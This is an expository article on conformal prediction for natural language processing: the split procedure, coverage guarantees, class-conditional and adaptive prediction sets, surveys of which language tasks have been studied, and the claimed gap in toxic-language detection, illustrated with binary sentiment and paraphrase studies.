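# Conformal prediction in natural language processing: the tasks studied and the gap in toxic-language detection

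## How conformal prediction works on text

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a machine-learning model's output into a set of answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance, say 90% of the time. The method works with a model that has already been trained and does not change it. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace the earliest form to work that Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published in 1998. They credit the "split" version, which needs less computation and is now the usual one, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

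Researchers adopted conformal prediction later in natural language processing, the field of building programs that classify, tag or write text or answer questions. They have applied it unevenly across tasks, and its use is less certain in toxic-language detection, which classifies text as abusive, hateful, threatening or insulting. A small moderation system that labels each comment as harmless, insulting or threatening can illustrate how the method works.

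### Why a classifier's probability is not an error rate

Most text classifiers end in a softmax step. The network computes a raw score z for every label, and the softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(y|x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here x is the text, y is a label, and the sum runs over all labels u. The formula does not guarantee that labels with an output of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, even though the outputs look like probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the outputs may be arbitrarily overfit to the training data.

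Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, list poor calibration, a mismatch between stated confidence and actual error, among the field's standing problems. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, add that the mismatch is often worse after developers have tuned a language model on instructions or on human ratings of its answers. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number T before the softmax. This flattens or sharpens the probabilities without changing the ranking of the labels. It may well help, but Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, point out that methods of this kind do not yield prediction sets with provable coverage on a finite sample.

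Conformal prediction uses the softmax scores as a rough guide to how well each label fits, then uses labelled examples not used in training to measure how low the correct label's score tends to fall.

### The split procedure, with an example

The user first chooses an error level α, the acceptable share of misses. An α of 0.1 sets a coverage target of 90%.

1. Train a classifier, or take an existing one, and freeze it.
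2. Set aside n labelled texts that played no part in the training. These are the calibration set.
3. For each calibration text, compute the nonconformity score of its true label, s(x, y) = 1 − p(y|x). A high score means that the classifier gave the right answer a low probability.
4. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂. The brackets mean rounding up. If that number is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
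5. For a new text, compute the score of every possible label and put into the prediction set each label whose score is at or below q̂.

Suppose nine calibration comments have the scores 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.80, and α is 0.2. Then (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62. A label enters the prediction set if 1 − p is at most 0.62, meaning its probability p is at least 0.38. The table shows the prediction sets for three new comments at this error level and two others. Probabilities are listed in the order harmless, insulting, threatening.

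| Comment | Probabilities | α = 0.3 (needs 0.56) | α = 0.2 (needs 0.38) | α = 0.1 (needs 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| B | 0.48, 0.41, 0.11 | none | harmless, insulting | harmless, insulting |
| C | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | none | none | all three |

At α = 0.2 the comments get one label, two labels and none. Comment C's set is empty because no label reached the threshold, which does not mean the comment is harmless, and a sensible system would probably pass it to a person. At α = 0.1 the threshold drops below all three of comment C's probabilities, so its set contains every label. At α = 0.05 nine examples are too few to support a 95% claim. The procedure calls for the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, so every comment gets every label.

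The "full" version of the method needs no separate calibration set, so it makes better use of scarce data. However, it retrains the model once for every candidate label of every new text, which usually takes too much computation for a large neural network.

### The coverage theorem

The central result has two halves. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, a condition that the next part takes up, then

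P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the prediction set for the new text X, and Y is its true label. If, in addition, no two scores are ever equal, the coverage also has a ceiling:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

So the prediction sets miss the correct answer no more often than the user allowed, and with a decent number of calibration examples, their coverage is not much higher than the user requested.

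The proof ranks the score of the new comment's true label together with the nine calibration scores. If all ten examples come from the same source in no particular order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when it ranks among the lowest eight of the ten. The probability is therefore 8/10, the 80% that the user asked for. In general, it is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). Rounding up never lowers this fraction and raises it by less than 1/(n+1), so the probability is at least 1−α and less than 1−α + 1/(n+1). The recipe adds 1 to n because the new example is ranked too.

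This argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, so a poor classifier gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger prediction sets.

Ties between scores weaken only the upper bound on coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this bound rises by the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. Campos and colleagues state both bounds without this qualification. Ties can easily occur with text because a confident classifier can output a rounded 1.00 for a large share of easy comments. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores to break ties.

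The coverage probability averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as the draw of the new text, but anyone who runs such a system has only one calibration set. Given that set, the long-run coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below the target. If the examples are independent and no scores are tied, this number follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution across calibration sets, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the coverage is typically between 0.88 and 0.92, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a calibration set of about that size. For the nine comments above, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around the 80% target, so they would be a poor basis for a moderation policy even though the theorem still holds.

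The guarantee also depends on using the calibration set only for calibration. If a team compares two classifiers on those examples and keeps the one with fewer errors, the classifier has been chosen for its performance on the calibration texts but not on the new text, so coverage of at least 1 − α is no longer guaranteed.

Conformal risk control extends the guarantee from coverage to the expected value of other losses, such as the share of true labels missed. Learn-then-test also works for losses that do not necessarily fall as the set grows.

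### Exchangeability, and how text breaks it

A sequence of examples is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint probability unchanged. Every example must have the same distribution, but the examples need not be independent. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite set, even though each draw affects the next.

Suppose a forum calibrates its classifier on comments from the spring. In the autumn a new insult spreads, spelled so that the classifier takes it for a harmless word. Comments with that insult can appear only at the end of the sequence, so the orderings are not equally likely and the rank argument, which assumes they are, fails. The classifier repeatedly gives the true label "insulting" a very low probability. The label's score then lands near the top of the ranking far more often than one time in ten, and the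 prediction sets miss it. The procedure does not check whether the orderings are equally likely, so it gives no warning.

Moving from one platform to another has the same effect, and so does using a calibration set with a different mix of topics from the incoming comments. Experiments can easily hide this problem, because randomly splitting one dataset into calibration and test examples makes them exchangeable. Correct coverage in such an experiment confirms that the code works, but it is weak evidence that coverage will hold on next year's comments.

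Conformal prediction is harder to apply to text that a model writes word by word, because each word depends on the words before it. Campos and colleagues call the exchangeability assumption incompatible with most methods of language generation, while Ashby and colleagues treat it as a mathematical approximation that makes useful guarantees possible. The first description is more careful, because a guarantee that rests on an approximation is itself approximate, and its error has to be measured or bounded. The main attempt to do so is weighted calibration, which gives more influence to the calibration examples that most resemble the new one.

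### Coverage on average and coverage for each class

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for some groups than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which group A makes up 90% of a population and group B 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B, coverage is exactly 90%.

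Moderation data come close to this pattern, because abusive comments are usually a small minority. If 10% of comments are toxic, a system can miss all of them and still meet a 90% target.

Class-conditional coverage rules this out. It demands that

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

To get it, the user sorts the calibration examples by true label and computes one threshold per label. If n_y calibration texts have the true label y, the threshold q̂_y is the ⌈(n_y+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores. The true label of a new text is unknown, so the procedure tries each label in turn and compares it with that label's own threshold:

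C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂_y}.

A prediction set can leave out the most probable label and include the least probable one. The thresholds might be 0.30 for harmless, 0.62 for insulting and 0.90 for threatening, because the classifier recognises harmless comments easily but tends to give real threats a low probability. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.70, 0.38 or 0.10, respectively, to enter the set. Comment B has probabilities of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11, so its set is {insulting, threatening}. This is the right result given the thresholds, because truly harmless comments seldom score as low as 0.48 for harmless, while true threats often score as low as 0.11 for threatening.

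Setting a separate threshold for each label requires more calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a label needs at least about 1/α calibration examples, or it enters every set regardless of the text. Even above that minimum, coverage is less predictable for a rare label. If 5% of 1,000 calibration comments are threats, the threshold for threats is based on only 50 examples. At α = 0.1, the Beta formula then gives the coverage for that class a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a single threshold based on all 1,000 comments.

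The same construction works for any fixed division of the examples into groups, whether by label, by a feature of the text such as its source or dialect, or by both. The general form is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, where inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual comment and still be informative without further assumptions. Suppose a method has this guarantee for every possible source of data. For any input x and any label y, however absurd, we can alter the source slightly so that with a tiny probability ε it produces exactly the pair (x, y). Under the altered source, y is the right label for x, so the set for x must contain y at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n examples includes the added pair with probability at most nε, so the method returns nearly the same sets on data from the original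 source. As ε shrinks to zero, it follows that the set for x contains y at least 90% of the time under the original source too. Since y was arbitrary, this is true of every label. The method is therefore no more informative than one that ignores the text, returning all labels 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

The theorem does not strictly cover comments, because they are strings of characters rather than points on a continuum, but the practical obstacle is the same. Setting a threshold for one exact comment requires calibration examples of that comment, and almost every comment longer than a few words is new. With no examples, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

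### The plain score and the cumulative score

Although coverage for every input is out of reach, some scores come closer to it than others. The plain score, 1 − p(y|x), uses only the probability of the label being scored. It tends to produce the smallest sets on average, but it covers easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely. Romano and colleagues attribute this to applying one threshold both to texts where a single label has nearly all the probability and to texts where the probability is spread across several labels. For Comment C, all three labels narrowly failed to meet the threshold, so the set was empty and could not contain the true label. The misses that α permits are concentrated in ambiguous comments, where a moderator most needs help.

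Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets, starts from an imaginary classifier that outputs the true probability of each label. To reach 90% coverage for a given text, it would add labels to the set, most probable first, until their probabilities totaled at least 0.9. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would keep the first two labels. For 50% coverage, the first label alone would give 60%, so the classifier would return an empty set one time in six to hit the target exactly.

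A real model's probabilities are unreliable, so the total at which to stop has to come from calibration. The score of a label is now the sum of its own probability and those of all labels ranked above it. For comment B the scores are 0.48, 0.89 and 1.00. The threshold is again the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, and the theorem applies unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the system adds labels until the running total reaches it, as in the variant that Angelopoulos and Bates describe. Comment A then gets one label, comment B two and comment C all three, whereas the plain score gave them one, two and none. The set now grows with the ambiguity of the text. The original version by Romano and colleagues also draws a random number to decide whether to keep the last label, which reduces the excess coverage and occasionally allows an empty set.

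Romano and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with ten labels and α = 0.1, and measured coverage on the slice of inputs where it was lowest. When they supplied the true probabilities, the adaptive sets kept 90% coverage even there, while the plain score fell significantly short with the same probabilities. When they estimated the probabilities instead, the adaptive sets' coverage was almost exactly 90% with a support vector classifier and slightly lower with a random forest. The adaptive sets were also a little larger than the plain score's sets.

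It is not yet clear how far this carries over to language. The advantage depends on the probabilities being at least roughly right for all the labels, and those at the lower end of a long list are often noise. A common refinement, regularised adaptive prediction sets, adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking. Ashby and colleagues report that it tends to give smaller and more stable sets.

### Set size, credibility and confidence

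Every valid score gives the promised coverage, so researchers compare methods by set size, usually the average number of labels per set over a group of test texts, which can be computed without true labels. Smaller sets are more useful only when coverage is equal, because any method can shrink its sets by missing the right label more often. If the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random groups of labels, just large enough to contain the right one at the required rate.

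The average set size can still be misleading. In the worked example at α = 0.2, the mean is exactly one, which sounds ideal, but only comment A has a set of that size. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend looking at the full distribution of set sizes. They also suggest grouping the test texts by set size and reporting the lowest coverage in any group.

When the only labels are toxic and non-toxic, a set that holds both is certain to be right and an empty set is certain to be wrong, as Shafer and Vovk (2007) observe in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. The 95% in a 95% set therefore describes the procedure before anyone looks at the text, not the probability that a particular set is right. Under the plain score, a single threshold cannot produce both empty and two-label sets. If the threshold is below 0.5, the two labels can never both qualify. If it is 0.5 or more, the likelier label always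 qualifies, so no set is empty. A classifier whose accuracy is comfortably above the coverage target thus produces empty sets, and one whose accuracy is well below it produces two-label sets.

The same sets have a second description, in terms of p-values. For each label y of a new text x, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as s(x, y), add one, and divide by n + 1:

p-value(x, y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

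A small p-value means that, if y were the true label, this text would be stranger than almost all of the calibration examples. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is greater than α. This gives the same set as the threshold rule, but the user does not have to choose α before computing the p-values.

The p-values also give two numbers for a system that must commit to a single label. Credibility is the p-value of the label it picks. Confidence is one minus the largest p-value among the other labels. Shafer and Vovk arrive at confidence from another direction, by asking how high the coverage level can go before a second label has to enter the set. For the three comments the nine calibration scores give these values:

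| Comment | p-values (harmless, insulting, threatening) | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Comment C has higher confidence than comment B, although the classifier is close to guessing on C. The other labels fit C badly, which raises confidence, but the chosen label fits just as badly, and only the credibility score shows this. Low credibility suggests that a text is unlike the calibration examples or that no label suits it, as with a comment in a language absent from the classifier's training data. The size of the calibration set limits the precision of both scores. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so with nine examples confidence can never exceed 0.9.

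## Which language tasks have been studied, by count

Researchers could try conformal prediction on almost any language task, and two surveys give the best picture of which tasks they have studied. The surveys differ in scope and method, so adding their counts together would be a mistake.

### The whole field, up to May 2024

Campos and colleagues set out to cover language tasks of every kind. They state no databases, search terms or rules for including a study. Their survey is a guide by specialists, some of whom wrote studies that it covers. A task's absence from the survey is only weak evidence that nobody had tried it. They give only one count, of computer-science papers on the preprint server arXiv that contain the phrase "conformal prediction". It rose from 16 in 2018 to 224 in 2023, but many of those papers may have nothing to do with language.

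The survey's chapter on applications describes 33 studies, counting each one once, and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and tagging | 14 | sentiment, paraphrases, parts of speech, news categories |
| Text generation | 12 | question answering, robot plans, choice of the next word |
| Evaluation | 3 | comparing language models, scoring translations |
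| Faster inference | 4 | stopping a model early, discarding unlikely labels |

The first group, classification and tagging, includes document retrieval, captions for medical images and a method for finding mislabelled training examples, as well as ordinary classifiers. Attention was moving towards generation. All 14 studies of classification and tagging date from 2019 to 2023, and all 12 studies of generation date from 2023 or 2024.

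### Translation quality, speech and faster inference

Not all of these uses produce a set of labels. When a program scores translation quality, for example, its output is a number, so the prediction set is an interval. In the simplest version, the nonconformity score is the distance between the program's score and the human score, and the interval extends by the threshold q̂ on either side of the program's score.

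Campos and colleagues describe two studies of this task. Giovannotti (2023) worked on quality estimation, which means scoring a translation without a human reference translation. The method predicts a score from the most similar examples and uses the distances to those neighbours to measure nonconformity. It produces a whole probability distribution around each estimate, which gives an interval.

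Zerva and Martins (2023), who also co-wrote the survey, studied scoring translations against a reference translation. They applied conformal calibration to uncertainty estimates from several other methods and found that the choice of estimate affected both the coverage and the width of the intervals. Coverage was also uneven across languages and levels of translation quality, which a marginal guarantee does not prevent. They showed that a variant that equalises coverage across groups can address this.

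In speech recognition, Ernez and colleagues (2023) applied conformal risk control to wav2vec 2.0, a model that transcribes speech. They controlled the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Controlling this rate suits the task better than plain coverage, because a long transcript with one wrong word is a miss under coverage but is usually still usable.

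Studies of faster inference use conformal prediction to save computing time. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes a text through a stack of layers. On an easy text, an early layer may give the same answer as the last one. Schuster and colleagues (2021) trained a small second classifier to predict, at each layer, whether stopping there would give the same answer as the full model. Conformal calibration sets the threshold for that prediction, and the model stops at the first layer that passes it. According to Campos and colleagues, this reduced running time on several classification and regression tasks. The method guarantees that the shortened model agrees with the full model at a rate the user picks, and when the full model is wrong, the shortened one will usually be wrong too.

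In a follow-up, Schuster and colleagues (2022) make the same kind of decision for each word a model generates. Choubey and colleagues (2022) save time in another way, by using a simple, fast classifier to build a prediction set and passing only the labels in that set to a slower language model. This is one of the more natural uses of a prediction set, since the slower model can still find the right label as long as the fast classifier included it in the set.

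CP-Router, a more recent method that Ashby and colleagues describe, chooses between two models by using the size of a prediction set as a signal of difficulty. The model that uses less compute first scores the options of a multiple-choice question. If its prediction set is small, CP-Router keeps that model's answer. If the set is large, CP-Router sends the question to a reasoning model that uses more compute. In tests, this used fewer tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes) than sending every question to the reasoning model, with similar and sometimes better accuracy. CP-Router itself picks the α that best spreads out the set sizes, so the coverage rate no longer expresses a level of error that the user chose.

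### Large language models, 2023 to early 2026

Ashby and colleagues reviewed only work on large language models. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an index of research papers, for all 16 pairings of four terms for conformal methods with four terms for language models. They added preprints and dissertations through Google Scholar. The searches returned 488 records. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 165, and reading the full texts left 106.

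To be included, a study had to be in English, adapt or propose a conformal method, and test at least one model that writes text. The authors also dropped papers below an internal quality threshold. Their methods section does not define this threshold, so another team could not reproduce the last step exactly.

The review came out in August 2026 in a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions A*, a Royal Society journal. Davie (2026) announced the issue for the publisher. *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, by Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, introduces the issue and gives the same total of 106 papers as the review's author manuscript. Nguyen is an author of both, so the preface does not independently confirm the total.

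Across the 106 studies, Ashby and colleagues found 53 tasks and 197 datasets. Open question answering, where the model writes its answer freely, accounts for 15%. Multiple-choice questions and reasoning account for 11% each, mathematics and reading comprehension for about 6% each, and fact verification for 3.8%.

These percentages are shares of task listings rather than studies, since many studies list several tasks and the figures fit only if each listing counts separately. The review's master table has 105 entries, a few of which cover two papers. Open question answering appears in 41 entries, or about 39%, compared with 15% of listings. Another 17 entries list multiple-choice questions without open ones, so more than half involve one or the other. The table's counts for other tasks are very uneven.

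| Task | Entries, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Open question answering | 41 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 29 |
| Planning for robots, vehicles and smart homes | 8 |
| Giving a text a label, such as its sentiment or topic | 6 |
| Turning a request into formal logic or a database query | 4 |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | 3 |
| Extracting entities or events | 2 |
| Machine translation | 1 |
| Toxicity detection | 1 |
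| Part-of-speech tagging | 0 |
| Syntactic parsing | 0 |

An entry can appear in more than one row. For example, the only entry on toxicity detection is also one of the six on labeling texts.

Convenience probably explains much of the skew toward question answering. A conformal experiment needs thousands of examples with known right answers, and question-answering benchmarks provide them for free. Two such benchmarks, TriviaQA for open questions and MMLU for multiple choice, account for 6.8% and 5.9% of the datasets used, while many others appear only once or twice. Ashby and colleagues recommend testing each method on at least four datasets that cover different kinds of task.

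The studies tested 224 different models, of which 81% have openly available weights and 32% belong to Meta's LLaMA family. Open models are easier to work with because researchers can see the probability of every candidate answer, which the standard scores require. A closed model may return only the finished text. Researchers have developed methods for that case, but they tested many of them on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The newest closed models in the table include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and no study tested a model from Anthropic. It is therefore largely unknown how well these methods work on the systems most people now use.

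### Other languages, parsing and dialogue

Most of the datasets in the review are in English. The exceptions include CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, and CSDS, a collection of Chinese customer-service conversations that one study used to test summaries. The only study of machine translation used data from a 2022 translation competition. Ashby and colleagues included only papers written in English, so they may have missed some work on other languages.

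No entry lists syntactic parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The closest work is four studies that turn ordinary requests into a formal language, two of them to give instructions to robots.

Few entries cover dialogue, even though people mostly use language models by chatting with them. Three include a task of picking the right reply, and all three take it from the same dataset. Two others have a model ask a series of questions before answering, which is closer to a conversation.

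The review also includes few studies on extracting names and facts from documents, but work on this task continues. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) presents a method with coverage guarantees for language models that extract medical terms from clinical text.

### Toxicity in the counts

Only one entry in the review's table lists toxicity detection. It is a broad test of a method that answers when the model is confident enough and otherwise defers. Toxicity is one of its nine tasks and accounts for two of its 32 datasets. Three other entries limit harm in the text a model writes. Two of them measure toxic output and one measures safety violations. Campos and colleagues mention toxicity only in model output, when they describe a study that bounds the worst-case toxicity of chatbots. That study is also one of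 the three in the later review.

One entry in 105 is weak evidence of neglect, because the review by Ashby and colleagues would miss most of the relevant work. They excluded studies that use only encoder-only models, the best known of which is BERT. An encoder-only model reads a whole text and turns it into a list of numbers, from which a small extra layer computes the probability of each label. It does not write text. Developers of toxicity classifiers commonly use these models because they need little computing power and work well for sorting large volumes of comments.

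The search terms further limit which papers were found, because each query required a phrase such as "large language models" in the title or abstract. A paper about a BERT classifier for abusive comments may well lack such a phrase.

None of the 14 classification and tagging studies that Campos and colleagues describe appears in the later review's table. This omission is reasonable in a review of large language models, but the table's six entries for labelling texts therefore do not measure how much work exists on text classification.

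The survey by Campos and colleagues includes encoder-only models but stops at May 2024, while the survey by Ashby and colleagues continues into 2026 but leaves those models out. Neither would include a conformal study of a BERT-based toxicity classifier from the autumn of 2024 or later.

### The claim that toxic-language detection is a gap

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) falls between the two surveys in this way and is also the source of the claim that conformal prediction for toxic-language detection has hardly been studied. The paper, which first appeared in November 2024, describes a conformal moderation system built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In the text as revised in 2025, the authors write that they "have not observed any instances in the literature" where conformal prediction was "specifically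 used for toxic language detection", except for the introductory examples in the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates.

They do not describe a search for such studies. The claim directly follows their summary of the survey by Campos and colleagues, which lists sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, tagging and other tasks but no toxicity classifier. They also draw on their own earlier review of research on toxicity detection, in which they found that most work ignored how confident a model is in its predictions. Only two of the studies they knew of explored how moderators and software might work together. One of these, by Kivlichan and colleagues, used several measures of uncertainty, but not conformal prediction, to decide which comments a person should check.

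This is decent evidence that the combination was rare. The authors knew the literature on toxicity well, and specialists in conformal prediction had listed no example from their side. But neither survey was designed to find studies combining the two subjects, and both could easily have missed a small number of them. Researchers publish on toxic language under many names, including hate speech, offensive language, abuse and cyberbullying. Conformal methods also go by several names, such as risk control and Venn-Abers prediction. One earlier study would be enough to refute the claim that none existed, and to establish it, someone would have to search named databases for combinations of both sets of terms and report the results.

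The word "specifically" in the claim probably excludes a paper that tests a general method on many datasets, one of which happens to contain toxic comments. It also excludes methods that limit the toxicity of a chatbot's output, because these take an existing toxicity classifier as given and apply the guarantee to the chatbot. The broad test in the later review does not contradict the claim as first made, because one of the three models tested was not released until January 2025.

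According to Ashby and colleagues, the number of papers on conformal prediction for large language models doubled between 2024 and 2025. If work on smaller classifiers grew at a similar rate, a claim that was fair in November 2024 might already have been out of date when the revised text appeared.

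## One label per text

Researchers who first applied conformal prediction to language often started with tasks where each text has one correct label out of two, such as classifying a film review as positive or negative, or an email as legitimate or not. The sentiment and paraphrase studies of 2020 to 2022 belong to that early phase. The trade-off between coverage and specificity is also easiest to see with two labels, because a prediction set can contain only one label, the other, both, or neither.

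### When a set counts as a decision

A set with one label classifies the text. A set with both labels or none gives the user no answer, so in practice the system has abstained. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat both cases as rejections. They attribute a set with both labels to ambiguity, because the text fits either label well, and an empty set to novelty, because the text fits neither, perhaps because the training data contained nothing like it.

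Whether an empty set indicates a novel text depends on the nonconformity score. It can indicate novelty if the score measures the distance to the nearest known example, because a strange text is far from all of them. With the plain score, 1 − p(y|x), an empty set indicates ambiguity instead. The two softmax probabilities add up to one, so both can fall short of the threshold only when they are close to 50–50. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a review in a language absent from its training data, the set will contain one label and look like any other single-label prediction.

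People may also read the 90% in a coverage target as the accuracy of the decisions, which it is not. With two labels, a double set is never wrong and an empty set always is, so every other miss has to fall on a single-label set. This gives the error rate of the decisions:

P(wrong | one label) = (α − P(empty)) / P(one label)

Two systems with the same 90% guarantee can differ in how often their single labels are wrong. Suppose one system processes 1,000 reviews at α = 0.1 and returns 600 single labels and 400 sets containing both labels. About 100 sets miss the true label, and all of them are among the 600, so about 17% of the single labels are wrong. A more accurate classifier might return 950 single labels and 50 empty sets. The empty sets account for 50 of the 100 misses, so only about 5% of the single labels are wrong.

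The calculation needs no true labels beyond the calibration set, so a team can count the empty and single sets in a day's texts at several error levels, plot the estimated error against the share of texts rejected, and pick a point on the curve. However, the estimate depends on the coverage. The formula is exact for a randomised version of the method that is given the true label after every prediction. A split system has one fixed calibration set, and with 1,000 examples its coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92, so the error estimated at 17% could be anything from 13% to 20%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used the formula for split systems without correcting for this, and supplied a corrected version.

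None of the three test datasets consists of raw text. The closest is Spambase, which represents each email by 57 numbers. A weak classifier maintains its coverage by rejecting most examples. On a chemistry dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier gave a single label to at most about 40% of the examples, so no choice of α could bring the rejection rate below about 60%.

### Film reviews, noisy and strange ones included

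In *BERT-based conformal predictor for sentiment analysis*, Maltoudoglou, Paisios and Papadopoulos (2020) used the Large Movie Review dataset of 50,000 film reviews. They fine-tuned BERT with one extra output layer and set aside some reviews for calibration. They scored each review by the largest gap between a class's predicted probability and its true value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. With two softmax probabilities, this equals the plain score, one minus the probability of the true label.

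They also had the system predict the single label with the higher p-value and report the prediction's credibility and confidence. These forced predictions were almost as accurate as those of BERT alone, even though some of the training data had been set aside for calibration, and they judged the prediction sets small enough to be useful. The result is good, but the task is easy. Film reviews are long, reviewers usually make their opinion plain, and the dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so there is no rare class that a single threshold might cover poorly.

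Messoudi and colleagues (2020) took the same task but changed what the score measures. A softmax classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the text. Density-based conformal prediction instead uses p(x|y), which is how common such a text is among reviews with a given label, positive or negative. The values for the two labels need not add up to one, so both can be high, which puts both labels in the prediction set, or both can be low, which leaves it empty.

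Campos and colleagues report that a noisy review received both labels and outlying reviews received none, while coverage held on the test data. The ambiguity and novelty readings require this behaviour, and the plain score cannot produce it. However, the evidence is a handful of illustrative reviews, so it does not show how often ordinary reviews would receive an empty set.

### When one label is rarer

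In *Transformer-based Conformal Predictors for Paraphrase Detection*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2021) moved to a less balanced task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which has 5,801 pairs of sentences from news websites, about two-thirds of them paraphrases. They fine-tuned BERT, held back a tenth of the 3,668 training pairs for calibration, and tested on 1,725 pairs.

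Overall coverage matched the target, but error rates differed sharply between the two labels. At α = 0.5, the sets missed 27% of the true paraphrases and 94% of the non-paraphrases, or 50% of all pairs. At α = 0.55 and above, no set contained the label "not a paraphrase". These error levels are too high for practical use, and lower ones limit how large the imbalance can be. If a third of the pairs are non-paraphrases and α is 0.1, the sets can still miss up to about 30% of the non-paraphrases, three times the error rate the user chose.

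Class-conditional calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each label, brought both error rates close to α. The paper also tests cross-conformal prediction, which doesn't require setting aside training data for calibration. This method divides the training set into ten parts, trains ten models that each leave out one part, calibrates each model on the part it left out, and averages the ten p-values. Training takes ten times as long, and coverage has no proven guarantee, although it held in these tests.

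| Method | Macro F1 | Average p-value of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.773 | – |
| Split | 0.776 | 0.114 |
| Split, class-conditional | 0.772 | 0.135 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.788 | 0.111 |
| Cross-conformal, class-conditional | 0.794 | 0.125 |

Macro F1 measures how good the forced predictions are, giving both labels equal weight, and higher is better. The last column measures set size, and lower is better. With two labels, it is the share of sets that include the wrong label, averaged over all possible error levels. This share is 11.4% under ordinary split calibration and 13.5% under class-conditional calibration. The increase seems small in return for equal treatment of the two labels, though it may be different at α = 0.1. The small calibration set is a bigger concern. It holds only about 120 non-paraphrases, so at α = 0.1 the coverage for that label varies between calibration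 sets with a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points.

Giovannotti and Gammerman then looked at pairs with low credibility. Paraphrases in this corpus share most of their words, so non-paraphrases that also share most of their words can get low credibility. One such pair describes a bomb that went off while the authorities waited for a bomb squad, and only one of the two sentences mentions that it killed a man. The annotators labelled the pair a non-paraphrase, BERT classified it as a paraphrase, and the credibility was 0.207. A reader could agree with either label, and they suggest using low credibility to find such debatable cases. Zhan and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to training data. They calibrated on a small set of carefully checked texts, used it to find training texts that were probably mislabelled, and removed or relabelled them. According to Campos and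 colleagues, this improved the resulting classifier at several levels of added label noise.

A credibility of 0.207 is close to the lowest possible under the plain score. With two labels, the chosen one always has a score of 0.5 or less, while every calibration text that the classifier gets wrong has a score of at least 0.5. Credibility therefore cannot fall much below the classifier's error rate, which was about 18% here. A rule that flags texts with credibility below 0.05 would never flag any on such a system.

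Norinder and Norinder (2022), in *Predicting Amazon customer reviews with deep confidence*, applied class-conditional calibration to unbalanced sentiment data from 12 categories of Amazon products. They reported that it handled the imbalance without balancing the classes first, for example by duplicating the rarer reviews. Their test was harder than most in that the test reviews were written later than the training reviews, and in some runs the model had been trained on a different product category. The results were still similar, which suggests that coverage can hold under a modest change of topic. All 12 categories come from one shop, though, so the study offers little evidence about moving between platforms.

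### Venn-Abers predictors

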